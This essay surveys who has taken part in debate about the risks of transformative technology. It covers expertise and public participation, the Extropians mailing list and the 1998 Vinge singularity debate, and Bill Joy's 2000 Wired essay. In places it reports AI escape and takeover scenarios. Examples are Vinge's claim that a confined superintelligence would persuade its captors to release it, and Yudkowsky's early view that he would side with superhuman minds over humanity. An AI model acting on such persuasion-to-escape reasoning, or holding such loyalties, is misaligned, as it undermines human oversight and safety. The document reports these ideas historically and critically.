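# Who Takes Part in Debate About the Risks of Transformative Technology

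## The risks in question and the ways of taking part

Transformative technology is technology that people expect to change human life at least as much as the industrial revolution did. People have applied the term to nanotechnology, genetic engineering, biomedical human enhancement and artificial intelligence (AI). Debate about the dangers began among small groups of scientists, science-fiction writers and enthusiasts. Since the 1990s it has spread through mailing lists, magazines, legislatures and panels of ordinary citizens, and in the 2020s the debate about AI reached a mass audience. The gravest danger under discussion is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Almost as often, people worry that a few people will control the technology or take most of the profit from it, and that human beings lack the moral capacity to handle it.

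People also disagree about who should take part in the debate. Everyone would live with the consequences, which is a reason to ask everyone, but there is also a case for asking the few people who understand the technology. Those people are hard to identify when nobody has built the technology yet.

### The singularity and the intelligence explosion

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design one better than itself, that machine could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the twentieth century ended.

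The date was wrong. The argument also depends on the assumption that each machine can improve on its own design enough to keep the chain going. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, the chain could slow down.

Good was mainly hopeful about the machine, and wrote that human survival depends on building one early, in a sentence quoted on the site organism.earth. The best-known passage says the machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good did not explore what would happen if it was not.

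Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He wrote that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the singularity because it is the point at which our models of the future stop working. From the start, the idea covered enhanced people as well as machines. Besides AI, Vinge described three other routes: large computer networks might "wake up", links between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhuman, or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect.

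Vinge thought physical extinction was one possible outcome, and perhaps not the most frightening. He considered three ways to avoid the danger and thought each would fail. Laws against such machines would fail because every advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage that a country forbidding it would only let someone else get there first. Confinement would fail because a machine that thought a million times faster than its captors would, given a few years, persuade them to release it. Built-in rules would make a machine less capable than one without them, so competition would favour the unsafe kind. The arguments about laws and rules assume that rivals cannot agree to hold back together. Vinge asserted this even of governments terrified of the outcome, but offered little evidence.

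In one paragraph from 1993, Vinge discussed worries about both elites and moral capacity. He had hoped that raising human intelligence would be safer than building a new one, but a reader of his draft pointed out that enhancement would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that evolution has taught people to see competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder than an enhanced human.

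### Expertise on a technology that does not exist

Vinge also reported wide disagreement among specialists at an August 1992 workshop on how to build a machine that thinks, held by the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation. Some participants believed the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power. Most expected hardware to match the brain in ten to forty years. Others suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believe, in which case, Vinge noted, computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion. Participants generally agreed that a machine could have a mind, which Vinge put down partly to the workshop's title, since doubters had little reason to come. This is self-selection, the bias that arises when people decide for themselves whether to join a forum, sign a letter or answer a survey.

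In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) distinguished kinds of expertise by what a person can do with it. Contributory expertise is enough to advance a field, while interactional expertise is enough to hold an informed conversation with the people who advance it, as a sociologist who has spent years among physicists can. The researchers whose own experiments or theories bear directly on a scientific dispute form its "core-set", often no more than a dozen people. Collins and Evans argued that a scientist outside that group has no more technical authority than any other citizen. Scientists further from the dispute tend to be more certain than those in the core-set, because they learn about it from summaries that omit unresolved questions.

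A technology that nobody has built has no core-set of this kind. A forecast that superhuman machines will arrive by a given year and prove dangerous combines claims about hardware, software, the behaviour of an unfamiliar kind of mind, and the conduct of rival firms and states. It also involves a judgement about what counts as a bad outcome. A chip designer can speak with authority about the hardware, but that training gives no special insight into what governments will do under pressure. Collins and Evans still allow for "referred expertise", the feel for technical work that someone who has mastered one science brings to managing projects in another, though they warn that people have often overrated it.

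Waiting until real experts exist does not solve the problem. *Technology Assessment 2.0* (Lin, 2011) quotes the technology scholar David Collingridge, who observed in 1980 that a technology is no longer easy to control once it is widespread enough for its unwanted effects to show. Debate could therefore have the most influence early, when its participants know the least.

Governments have tried to fill the gap with advisers. The US Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment, which produced about 750 reports and assessments over 23 years and closed on September 29, 1995, two years after Vinge's talk. Lawmakers want "neutral competence" from such a body. *The Future of Technology Assessment* (Rodemeyer, Sarewitz and Wilsdon, 2005) uses the term for advice from people who know the subject and favour no particular policy. The office's founders had also wanted it to look far ahead, but it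 largely gave that up when members of Congress complained. Some saw no practical use in it, and others feared that forecasts would lead to regulation. By the later 1990s, when arguments about the singularity were gathering pace online, Congress had no office of its own to assess them.

### Three arguments for letting the public in

The classic arguments for public participation come from disputes over pollution, nuclear power and toxic waste. Daniel Fiorino, an official at the US Environmental Protection Agency, set out three of them in a 1990 article. The normative argument is that people who must live with a risk have a right to a say in it, whether or not they choose well. The instrumental argument is that participation builds trust, and that people more readily accept decisions they helped make. The substantive argument is that participation improves decisions, because ordinary people's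 judgements about risk can be as sound as experts' judgements, and sometimes sounder.

These arguments do not always support the same practices. An agency that cares only about trust can hold a hearing after it has made up its mind, which does nothing for anyone's rights. Fiorino used democratic criteria to compare five ways for the public to influence decisions (hearings, ballot initiatives, surveys, negotiated rule making and citizens' review panels). A year earlier, in *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process*, Fiorino had described a "participatory dilemma" in which Americans expected more influence over such decisions than their institutions gave them, while interest groups and professionals accounted for most participation at the national level.

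The claim that participation improves decisions can be tested. The National Research Council's *Public Participation in Environmental Assessment and Decision Making* (2008) concluded that participation raises both the quality and the legitimacy of federal agencies' environmental decisions when the agencies do it properly. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press highlighted the study's warning that participation done poorly "has done more harm than good". The finding therefore supports well-run participation but gives little support to participation in general. It also comes from settings where an agency had a duty to make a decision, whereas people arguing about superhuman intelligence in the 1990s had no such agency to address.

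Douglas (2005), in *Inserting the Public into Science*, gave another reason for involving the public. Suppose a researcher must decide whether borderline results count as a sign that a chemical is harmful. Counting them risks a false alarm that costs the manufacturer money, while dismissing them risks missing a real danger to people who breathe the chemical. The data cannot show which mistake is worse, so the researcher has to weigh them by some set of values, and Douglas argued that in a democracy a small group should not quietly use its own. Citizens can supply those values, help frame the problem, and contribute knowledge of local conditions. Local knowledge is scarce when nobody has yet lived with the technology, but citizens can contribute values and framing from the start.

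### The deficit model and the sheep farmers

Scientists and officials have often explained public worry about a technology with the "deficit model", which holds that people object because they do not understand the technology and that the remedy is to teach them. Levidow (2007), in *Contesting Lay/Expert Boundaries*, found this kind of explanation in the European conflict over genetically modified crops. Levidow argued instead that governments had provoked the suspicion they complained of by promoting particular technologies as if they were objective necessities.

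The public can indeed be ignorant about a technology. Lin cites American surveys from the 2000s in which only about a quarter of the public favoured genetically modified ingredients in the food supply, while most people believed, wrongly, that they had never eaten any. By one estimate, such ingredients were in 75 percent of processed foods in US grocery stores. But the deficit model is correct only if ignorance causes the opposition, so that informing people would end it.

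The sociologist Brian Wynne's best-known evidence against the deficit model comes from the hill farms of Cumbria, in north-west England, where rain brought down radioactive fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident. Government scientists had to advise on how to manage the contaminated sheep. In Collins and Evans's account of Wynne's study, the farmers knew a great deal that was relevant, about how sheep behave on the fells and where the rainwater goes, but the scientists were reluctant to learn from them. The farmers had also worked for decades near the Windscale-Sellafield nuclear plant, and long dealings with its managers had made them wary of official statements. Wynne's criticism is that, under the deficit model, only the public is at fault. Here the experts lacked knowledge too, and the farmers' distrust was a judgement about an institution based on experience, so a lesson in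 radiation physics would not have changed their view.

One case cannot show that public distrust is always well founded. It does show that distrust is poor evidence of ignorance.

### The case for limits

Collins and Evans accept everything Wynne said about the farmers, but they disagree with readers who took the farmers to represent the public. They argue that the farmers were experts without certificates, few in number and knowledgeable about one subject, and that the phrase "lay expertise" hides this. Cardiff University's *Key Concepts*, a glossary of this school's terms, uses "folk-wisdom view" for the mistake of concluding from the fact that some lay people acquire expertise that lay people in general have it.

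Collins and Evans argue that earlier scholars solved the "problem of legitimacy" by showing that decisions should draw on more than a closed circle of certified experts, but left a "problem of extension" because they didn't establish how far participation should widen. Collins and Evans would set the limit by leaving technical questions to people with relevant experience, certified or not, and opening political questions to everyone, with scientists taking part as ordinary citizens. To show the danger of mixing the two, the glossary gives the example of British politicians in the early 2000s who played on parents' fears of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine by citing a scientific controversy that did not exist.

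In 2005 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed giving authority over risks to experts largely insulated from politics, arguing that psychological and social mechanisms inflate public fear. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues replied in *Fear of Democracy* (2005) that people's perceptions of danger are tied to their visions of a good society, so an official who treats those perceptions as mere mistakes dismisses political views as well as factual ones.

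Much depends on whether technical questions can be separated from political ones. If Douglas is right, values enter when a specialist interprets the data, and no division of labour keeps them out. In *Constructing Expertise* (2003), Arie Rip objected to starting from core-sets, and Collins and Evans did build their case on remote problems such as the detection of gravitational waves. Sheila Jasanoff, another scholar of science and society, has stressed the importance of who chooses the questions. She said in 2021 that unless societies ask the questions people care about, science will not produce the right answers for them. The separation works well for a narrow question with plenty of data, such as whether a vaccine causes a disease. It is weakest where specialists have little data and must choose their assumptions, as in forecasts about technology that does not exist.

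### Asilomar, 1975

In February 1975, biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in Pacific Grove, California, to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. They had recently learned to make it by transplanting genes from one organism into another, and some feared that an altered microbe would escape and spread. The participants, mostly invited scientists, agreed on safety rules that required stricter precautions for experiments they judged more dangerous.

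Admirers call this responsible because the scientists raised the alarm about their own work and restrained it before anyone had come to harm. Critics, including researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison writing in The Conversation in 2023, point out that the public had almost no part in the deliberations. The Wisconsin researchers argued that wider input would probably have put cost and access on the agenda, and might have prevented the high price of recent gene-editing treatments for sickle cell disease. The claim about price is a stretch, since much besides a 1975 conference shaped the price of a medicine nearly fifty years later. The complaint about the agenda is stronger. By Collins and Evans's division, the biologists were the right people to say how to contain a bacterium, but they had no special standing on who should be able to afford the results.

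Some people join such debates by invitation. Organisers of a citizens' panel recruit people to resemble the population, while participants in a mailing list or an open letter select themselves. The results range from binding rules to a change in what people think is worth discussing, and sometimes there is no traceable effect. Comparing such different forums means asking the same questions about each: who took part, how they got in, and what resulted.

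## The Extropians mailing list and the singularity debate of 1998

Much of the early argument about Vinge's singularity took place on an email list run by the Extropians, a small and mostly American group who wanted technology to free people from ageing, death and other biological limits. Their leader was Max O'Connor, a British student who left Oxford for a doctorate in philosophy at the University of Southern California and renamed himself Max More, as a reminder always to improve. In 1988 More and another graduate student, who wrote as T.O. Morrow, started a magazine called *Extropy*, a word they used for the opposite of entropy. They printed 50 copies of the first issue, according to Ben Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed*. The email list followed in 1991 and a non-profit, the Extropy Institute, in 1992. One of the founders later recalled on the site Roots of Progress that they had no money,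 and that Silicon Valley gave millions only to later organisations.

More set out the group's beliefs in a list of principles that he kept revising. In the early 1990s these were boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. Hughes (2002), in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, traced the last of these to Friedrich Hayek and Ayn Rand, and to the belief that markets create order while the state stifles it. Hughes shared the Extropians' hopes for technology but wanted a more democratic movement, so his history is partly an argument against them. Outsiders could be harsher. McClellan (1995), in *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the British newspaper The Observer, called them a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult" whose members wanted to privatise the oceans and the air. More's *The Extropian Principles* (1998) softened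 the politics, replacing "spontaneous order" with an "open society" under the rule of law.

### Joining the list

A program on a central computer stored subscribers' addresses and forwarded every message to all of them. Replies usually carried the subject line of the original message, so readers could follow one argument and delete the rest. More (1997) explained in *Extropy Institute information* that people could join by sending the program an email containing only the words "subscribe extropians" and an address. Subscribers did not have to be members of the institute, and membership cost $30 a year in the United States. More (1998), in *META: Extropians list to become two lists*, announced a separate list for paying members who did not want to keep debating the basics. The original list would stay open to "Extropian, non-Extropian, and anti-Extropian alike".

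*An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* describes a search tool covering about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, or about 45 messages a day. Statistics forwarded by Wilson (1994), in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23*, show only 24 messages in a quiet period of less than two weeks, while the August 2000 folder of the *Extropians* archive holds 1,633. Hughes noted that most people who called themselves Extropians had never met another one. Subscribers included the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and Julian Assange, who later founded WikiLeaks.

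The list's members were still a narrow group. Hughes reports a poll of them from early 2002 in which more than 80 percent were male, more than half were under 30, and 56 percent called themselves libertarians or anarchists. The respondents were self-selected, but the institute's own records also suggest that few women took part. An officer of the institute, replying to Graps (2001) in *re: anybody out there?*, put the share of women among its paying members at 12.6 percent. Amara Graps, who worked at a German physics institute, had guessed 20 to 30 percent, because about a third of the people she saw at the group's conferences were women. The list drew on fields that were already mostly male, and Graps recalled that only about one in ten students in her American physics courses had been a woman.

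Aegis (1998), in *Re: Where are the Women?*, described being the first woman to post to a sister list of the Extropians list, for the wider transhumanist movement, which favours using technology to surpass human limits. At least fifteen men told her they did not want women there, and two asked the list's owner to remove her. Other men defended her, and she stayed. Subscribing took only one email, but over the next two years many women wrote to her to say that they had read one or both lists for a while and then left, most of them citing misogyny.

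The membership was also geographically narrow. E. Shaun Russell, the institute's operations officer, reported in December 2001 that 5 percent of members lived in Canada, 2.5 percent in England and 1.8 percent in Germany, with most of the others in the United States. He added that Sweden and Australia had many Extropians who had never paid to join.

### Hanson's experiment

Robin Hanson, an economist then at the University of California, Berkeley, thought that people constantly talked about the singularity but hardly examined it, because their conversations ranged too widely for anyone to stay on one claim long enough to test it. In 1998 he tried to fix this by focusing discussion on Vinge's version of the idea. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) describes how he invited 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered each of them. Anyone could then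 debate the results on the Extropians list for two weeks from September 6.

In *Vinge Discussion will be 9/6-19*, Hanson (1998) told subscribers that Vinge and the commenters would receive every message with "singularity" in its subject line. He asked readers to forward him the best posts for publication, and passed on a warning from Vinge, who was teaching, that his replies might be slow or brief.

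Hanson published the names of all 34 invitees, including himself, but not their occupations. The table sorts them by their main field in 1998. The sorting is approximate because several had two careers and some were still students.

| Main field | Invited | Commented |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and AI | 11 | 4 |
| Physics, mathematics, chemistry and nanotechnology | 8 | 2 |
| Biology and neuroscience | 4 | 1 |
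| Writing and journalism | 4 | 2 |
| Economics | 3 | 1 |
| Philosophy | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 2 | 1 |

The only woman invited was Gayle Pergamit, co-author of a popular book on nanotechnology. She did not comment, so all thirteen commenters were men. Most of the famous invitees did not comment either, including Minsky, the roboticist Hans Moravec, the physicist Freeman Dyson and I. J. Good, whose idea of an intelligence explosion was under discussion. Hanson had invited no politicians, serving officials, trade unionists or clergy, and apart from three economists, almost nobody who studied societies for a living.

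In Vinge's experience, most people who heard the idea doubted that anyone could build a machine as intelligent as a human. He noticed that the commenters were unusual because they mostly accepted that such a machine could be built, and instead disputed his claim that nobody could know what superhuman minds would be like. As a result, the claim that most outsiders found hardest to believe got the least scrutiny.

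The open stage of the debate added few new people to the published record. Hanson's selection of fifteen posts, by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), has eight authors, all men. Apart from Vinge, only Mike Lorrey was not already on the list of invitees. Other subscribers also took part, and a different editor might have chosen more of their posts.

An open mailing list could still admit people a university seminar would have turned away. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the most forceful defender of the singularity in the debate, turned nineteen during it and had not attended high school or college. He was on Hanson's list with Dyson and Minsky because he had written about the subject online.

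### Could anyone understand a posthuman?

Vinge had said that posthumans, the superhuman successors of present-day people, would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Hal Finney, a programmer known for his work on encryption, considered the same analogy with insects in place of goldfish. He wrote that insects may understand nothing, but they behave as if they had a simple model of the world, and within its limits that model often works on humans. Butterflies avoid large animals, which is a good rule with people, since some try to catch them. Lice and cockroaches benefit from living with us. Finney concluded that people might predict some simple things about posthumans without understanding their thoughts.

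Finney's argument is a good answer to the claim that nothing can be known, but it is less reassuring than it sounds. The butterfly's rule protects it from a child with a net but not from a pesticide or a plough. Cockroaches cope with people because those that could not cope died over many generations, and humanity might get only one try. People would most want to predict whether posthumans would leave them alive, and Finney's argument gives no reason to think that this is one of the simple things to predict.

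Hanson argued in his own comment that goldfish fail to understand us because they cannot think abstractly at all. People can, so someone could explain even a much more capable mind to them, at least in outline. Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against this. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he had come to find a tamer picture plausible, in which the conscious part of a superhuman mind is no deeper than a person's but has far better intuition to draw on. He restated his position in a form much weaker than "unknowable" and much easier to defend. Superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued, he said, and it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past.

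Bostrom observed in his comment that if nobody could know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody would have any reason to try to make it go well, since they could not tell which actions would help. Vinge came close to conceding this when he wrote that, if the change came slowly, speculating about what superhumans would be like was "a matter of life and death".

### How fast could growth be?

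Hanson cared most about timing. His opening post, *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, said that most people would accept that a billion years might transform the world beyond imagining, but Vinge suggested a few years. Vinge reasoned that progress would speed up because computers run simulations faster than brains do. Hanson answered that progress had accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster over the past century without speeding up progress very much.

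Finney suggested that computers had so far been too small a part of the world's total thinking power to make a difference, but that they would supply most of it within a few decades if their power kept doubling. Hanson granted this for the sake of argument, but replied that even then the economy might double every two years, and he was not sure that was fast enough for Vinge. That would still be growth of about 41 percent a year, which no country has ever sustained. The two men disagreed as much about whether to call that a singularity as about what would happen.

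Yudkowsky's essay *Staring into the Singularity*, first written in 1996, made the clearest argument for something faster. Suppose researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, and are themselves computers. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three, and so on. The total time, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, adds up to four years, at which point computing speed is, in theory, infinite.

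Hanson objected that research does not work like this. The number of people working on computer hardware had grown over half a century, yet the doubling time had not shrunk in proportion, and no one would expect hiring twice as many engineers next year to halve it. He had no figures and asked whether anybody on the list did.

The objection's effect depends on how much more thinking each doubling needs than the one before. If each needs *r* times as much, and the first takes two years, then the *n*th doubling after the first takes 2 × (*r*/2)ⁿ years. In Yudkowsky's example, *r* is 1. If *r* is exactly 2, every doubling takes two years, which is ordinary exponential growth, and if *r* is larger, progress slows down. Hanson's evidence suggests that *r* is more than 1, because a growing workforce achieved only a steady pace. It does not suggest that *r* is as high as 2, because the workforce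 would then have had to double every two years, becoming more than 30 million times larger over fifty years. If *r* is 1.5, the explosion still happens, but it takes eight years instead of four.

So Hanson's evidence on hardware did not rule out an explosion. Max More had already made a better objection in his comment, where he said he expected a "surge" instead of a singularity. Fast minds would still have to run experiments and wait for the results, raise money and get slower people to cooperate. If every new generation of chips needs six months in a factory, the doubling time cannot fall below six months, however quickly the designers think. The dispute therefore depends on how much research time is spent waiting rather than thinking, which nobody on the list tried to measure.

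Yudkowsky answered that he had meant his arithmetic to illustrate positive feedback. The scenario was not plausible as it stood, he said, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and, above all, minds that were better and not merely faster. He argued that once technology can improve intelligence, the rate of progress depends on how far progress has already gone, and that this kind of feedback tends to run to extremes. His description of positive feedback is fair, but he assumed that the feedback would be strong enough, which is what Hanson had questioned.

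Yudkowsky's real reason was that he thought he could build an intelligence with superhuman scientific abilities within five years, given computing power equal to a human brain and the help of a "Manhattan Project". He expected the singularity to follow between an hour and a year later. He never got such a project, so the forecast was never tested. He admitted to having only an amateur's grasp of nanotechnology and quantum computing, and said he relied on Drexler for the assurance that very fast hardware was possible. He added that if Drexler doubted that anyone could program such hardware, he would reassure Drexler in turn. Yudkowsky saw the humor in this. In a parody of the King James Bible posted the same day, he described a singularity that appeared to each man in the terms of his own profession, including an economist who found it contrary to all the laws of economics.

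By then Hanson had given up on his plan. Participants kept arguing for their own versions of the singularity, and Vinge was reluctant to argue for his. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, protested that Vinge was busy and that a sound defence by somebody else should count. Hanson thought Yudkowsky's assumptions were too unusual to stand in for Vinge's. On September 16 Vinge posted a list of possible outcomes in order of likelihood. The first was a very hard takeoff, in which superhuman intelligence emerges extremely fast from a network of many small computers. The second was no singularity, because people never learn to manage complex software. Hanson replied that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". A few days later Mitchell Porter, an Australian participant, said he had settled the remaining questions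 by flipping a coin.

Hanson left readers to judge whether the experiment had worked. The discussion did not stay on one subject or reach an agreed conclusion, but it led Vinge to narrow his claim and admit that his views on speed were a separate matter, which years of looser talk had not done. *The Transhumanist Reader*, an academic anthology, later reprinted the discussion as *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013). Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the question of speed on a blog ten years after the first debate.

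### Danger among the optimists

Most Extropians wanted the technology as soon as possible. Hughes wrote that catastrophic risks occasionally came up on the list, and that members generally dismissed them as easy to fix or worth accepting for the rewards. He also pointed out that belief in a coming singularity required no collective action. On that view, the best way for each person to prepare was to keep up with the technology.

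Vinge was among the exceptions. In his replies to the commenters, he wrote that the singularity could have side effects "such as the destruction of humanity", and that he hoped for a slow transition because it would be far safer. He also imagined two countries, each convinced that whichever built a superhuman mind first would win a final victory. As each spied on the other, the race would come down to its last few hours, and both would take enormous chances. "That might be a real extinction event," he wrote. The danger in this story comes more from rivals afraid to slow down than from the machine, and in 1993 he had given the same reason for thinking that laws would fail.

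The debate also touched on who would benefit. The novelist and physicist Gregory Benford predicted in his comment that most of humanity would take no part in a singularity, and that those who did would need protection from everyone else. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher, asked whether one small group might get far enough ahead to dominate the rest. He thought this unlikely, since new technology spreads through trade and imitation, and even the United States had failed to keep nuclear weapons to itself. That example is only partly comforting, because half a century after the American monopoly ended, only a handful of states had the bomb. Vinge expected something like a third world scattered through every country, perhaps "city block by city block". Some on the list did not see inequality as a problem. Lorrey compared people outside the technological vanguard to "savages", and said there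 would always be niches and reservations for them. Moravec, who sat on the institute's board, called the social consequences of robots overtaking people "largely irrelevant" when a critic asked about them.

Transhumanists outside the libertarian core were more willing to put the danger in writing. Bostrom had organised the World Transhumanist Association as a broader alternative to the Extropy Institute. In 1998 he, Sandberg, Aegis, the philosopher David Pearce and several dozen others began to draft its founding declaration, and they published a first version in 1999. They warned against needless bans on technology, but also wrote that it would be tragic if intelligent life died out through a disaster or war involving advanced technologies. They called for forums where people could "rationally debate what needs to be done". The Extropians' leaders were more worried about opposition to new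 technology. In 2001 Natasha Vita-More, an artist and Max More's wife, announced a political action group to defend it against critics ranging from Greenpeace to Bill Joy, a computer scientist who had proposed giving up some lines of research.

### From speed to safety

Yudkowsky had no patience with such worries in 1998. In his comment for Hanson, he wrote that his first loyalty was to the singularity, and that he would side with superhuman minds over humanity if he had to choose. He supposed that moral questions have true answers, and that a more intelligent being would be better at finding them and more inclined to act on them. If so, the best thing anyone could do for the world was to build such a being quickly. He did discuss safety but, contrary to the view he later became known for, he wrote that programmers should not impose goals on an AI, because imposed goals could go wrong in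 ways nobody foresaw.

Bostrom had rejected that reasoning in his own comment in the same collection. He argued that not every sufficiently intelligent mind would turn to a worthy purpose. A superintelligence would keep the fundamental values its makers gave it, and it could devote itself to filling the universe with park benches, though he found it hard to see why anyone would build one that did. He allowed that its makers might give it the wrong values by accident. If Bostrom was right, building the machine sooner did no good in itself, because the outcome would depend on the values its makers gave it.

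In April 1999 Yudkowsky started a new mailing list for "Singularitarians", people who wanted to bring the singularity about "as fast as possible". In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) explained that readers of the Extropians list had complained about too little practical discussion, too few people with the resources to do anything, and too many poor posts. His charter therefore barred debate about the singularity itself. Members could not discuss whether a given future was desirable, or debate philosophy, ethics or morality in general, though they could briefly cite an ethical principle against a specific proposal. He referred anyone who wanted such arguments to the Extropians list.

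Yudkowsky approved each member of the Singularitarian list himself, based on a proposed first post, a link to the person's work, or a short account of their interests and resources. He admitted that the standards were unfair. The movement had plenty of brains and little money, so he expected to relax the rules for "any random millionaire" with a slight interest. In *Singularitarians policy*, Yudkowsky (1999) denied that the list was only for the rich and welcomed students, writers and volunteers. He turned away people who were merely curious because he thought members would share business ideas less freely in front of them, and he suggested sending the Extropians a weekly summary. A rule like this may help a group get things done, but it also meant that the people most committed to building the technology had agreed not to discuss on the list whether anyone should build it.

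Yudkowsky's next list, SL4, was open to discussion of danger. Its name stood for "Shock Level Four", the top of his scale for how strange a future a person could contemplate calmly. Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its first message to February 6, 2000, and gives its subjects as transhumanism, superintelligent AI and existential risk. Discussion still had limits. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, called SL4 a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one, and said that its members usually preferred advanced topics to going over the basics again.

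In July 2000 Yudkowsky and two supporters, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI by building it. In 2001 Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length proposal for designing an AI that would be and remain benevolent towards people. He still wanted to build the machine soon, but he no longer assumed that intelligence alone would make it good. Over the next few years he came to think that a superintelligence would by default pursue goals with no place for human beings, and that nobody should build one before learning how to choose its goals. In autobiographical posts in 2008 he described his earlier confidence as a serious error. By then the institute had moved to Silicon Valley and worked mainly on the dangers of AI. In 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

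## Bill Joy's essay in Wired and its readers, 2000

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make human beings extinct. The Extropians had already debated these subjects by email, but Joy's essay brought them to American newsstands on March 13, 2000, on the cover of *Wired*, a magazine that had championed digital technology for most of a decade. Joy was co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, had started the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and had co-chaired a presidential committee on information technology, so readers could not easily dismiss him as an enemy of progress.

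Joy's alarm began with a chance meeting in a hotel bar in autumn 1998. He was sitting with the Berkeley philosopher John Searle when the inventor Ray Kurzweil came over and resumed an argument with Searle about whether people would turn into robots or merge with them. Kurzweil gave Joy part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Joy had heard such talk before and taken it for science fiction. He had also admired Eric Drexler's account of nanotechnology in the 1980s, until physicists persuaded him that it might not work. In the summer of 1999 a physicist told him that electronic circuits made from single molecules were now practical, and he came to think again that nanotechnology could work.

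On October 2, 1999, Joy tried out the argument in a short talk to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which had just elected him. In the published text, *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (Joy, 2000), he asked the academy to help bring together a diverse group to discuss what humanity wanted to become. The academy could not print the talk until the following spring because Joy had an agreement with *Wired*.

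### Self-replication and knowledge

Joy's argument began with self-replication. A bomb explodes once, but each of the three technologies could produce something that copies itself, such as an engineered microbe, a microscopic robot or an intelligent machine, and the copies could do the same. A device that copied itself every hour would become more than 16 million devices within a day if it did not run out of material or energy. Joy had worked for 25 years on computer networks, where runaway copying at worst disables a machine or a network. He argued that it could do far more damage in the physical world. His most extreme example came from Drexler, who had warned that tough artificial "bacteria" might outcompete real ones and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. Nanotechnologists called this the "gray goo problem".

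Joy then considered who could cause such a disaster. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes had usually required large facilities. The new technologies would need none of these. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them," he wrote, and he called the result knowledge-enabled mass destruction. His greatest fear about genetic engineering was a designed plague like the one in Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist takes revenge for the murder of his family. Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", had killed three people with bombs over 17 years. Joy thought the world was lucky that Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist.

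Joy also thought that the people developing these technologies had little reason to warn anyone. Governments had built the weapons of the twentieth century in their own laboratories, but companies were developing the new technologies to sell and would not profit from publicising the dangers.

Joy's argument does not fit all three technologies equally well. Hal Finney, who had taken part in the 1998 debate, told the Extropians list that Joy should not have lumped them together. Finney thought the main danger of nanotechnology was misuse, since most nanomachines would not be able to copy themselves, an ability that would make them bulky and slow. He considered biotechnology more prone to accidents, because living things already reproduce. With AI, he saw the problem as how to live in a world where people might not be the most intelligent beings, rather than copying or misuse. Joy's reasoning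 is most convincing for biology, where self-copying organisms exist and thousands of people learn to alter them as part of an ordinary education.

Joy expected computers in 2030 to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, a doubling every eighteen months for thirty years. He thought this would make an intelligent robot possible. He also thought it quite likely that within twenty years someone would work out how to build assemblers, machines that make products molecule by molecule. Nobody had built one by 2020. Ball, in *Techno-pipe dreams*, notes that nanotechnology inspired both the utopias and the nightmares of the late 1990s, when AI seemed to be making little progress.

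Joy relied on two people's personal judgements for the probability of extinction. The philosopher John Leslie put it at 30 percent or more, and Kurzweil gave humanity a "better than even chance of making it through". Neither man estimated how much the policy Joy proposed would reduce the risk.

### The atomic scientists

Joy drew a historical lesson from the scientists who built the atomic bomb. J. Robert Oppenheimer led the work at Los Alamos because he feared that Hitler might get the bomb first. When Germany surrendered in May 1945, some of the physicists thought perhaps they should stop. Oppenheimer argued for carrying on, so that the new United Nations would know about atomic weapons when it began its work. Joy suspected the more likely reason was momentum, as the first test was only weeks away. The physicists went ahead with the test even though an early calculation had suggested the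 explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. A revised calculation put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million.

After Hiroshima, many of the scientists felt that nobody should drop another atomic bomb, but the United States bombed Nagasaki three days later. An American plan for international control went to the United Nations in 1946 and failed. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and by 1955 both countries had tested hydrogen bombs. Joy concluded that a project can outlast the reason for starting it, and that scientists should take personal responsibility before a technology exists. He thought the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists discuss arms control, began about fifteen years too late, in 1957.

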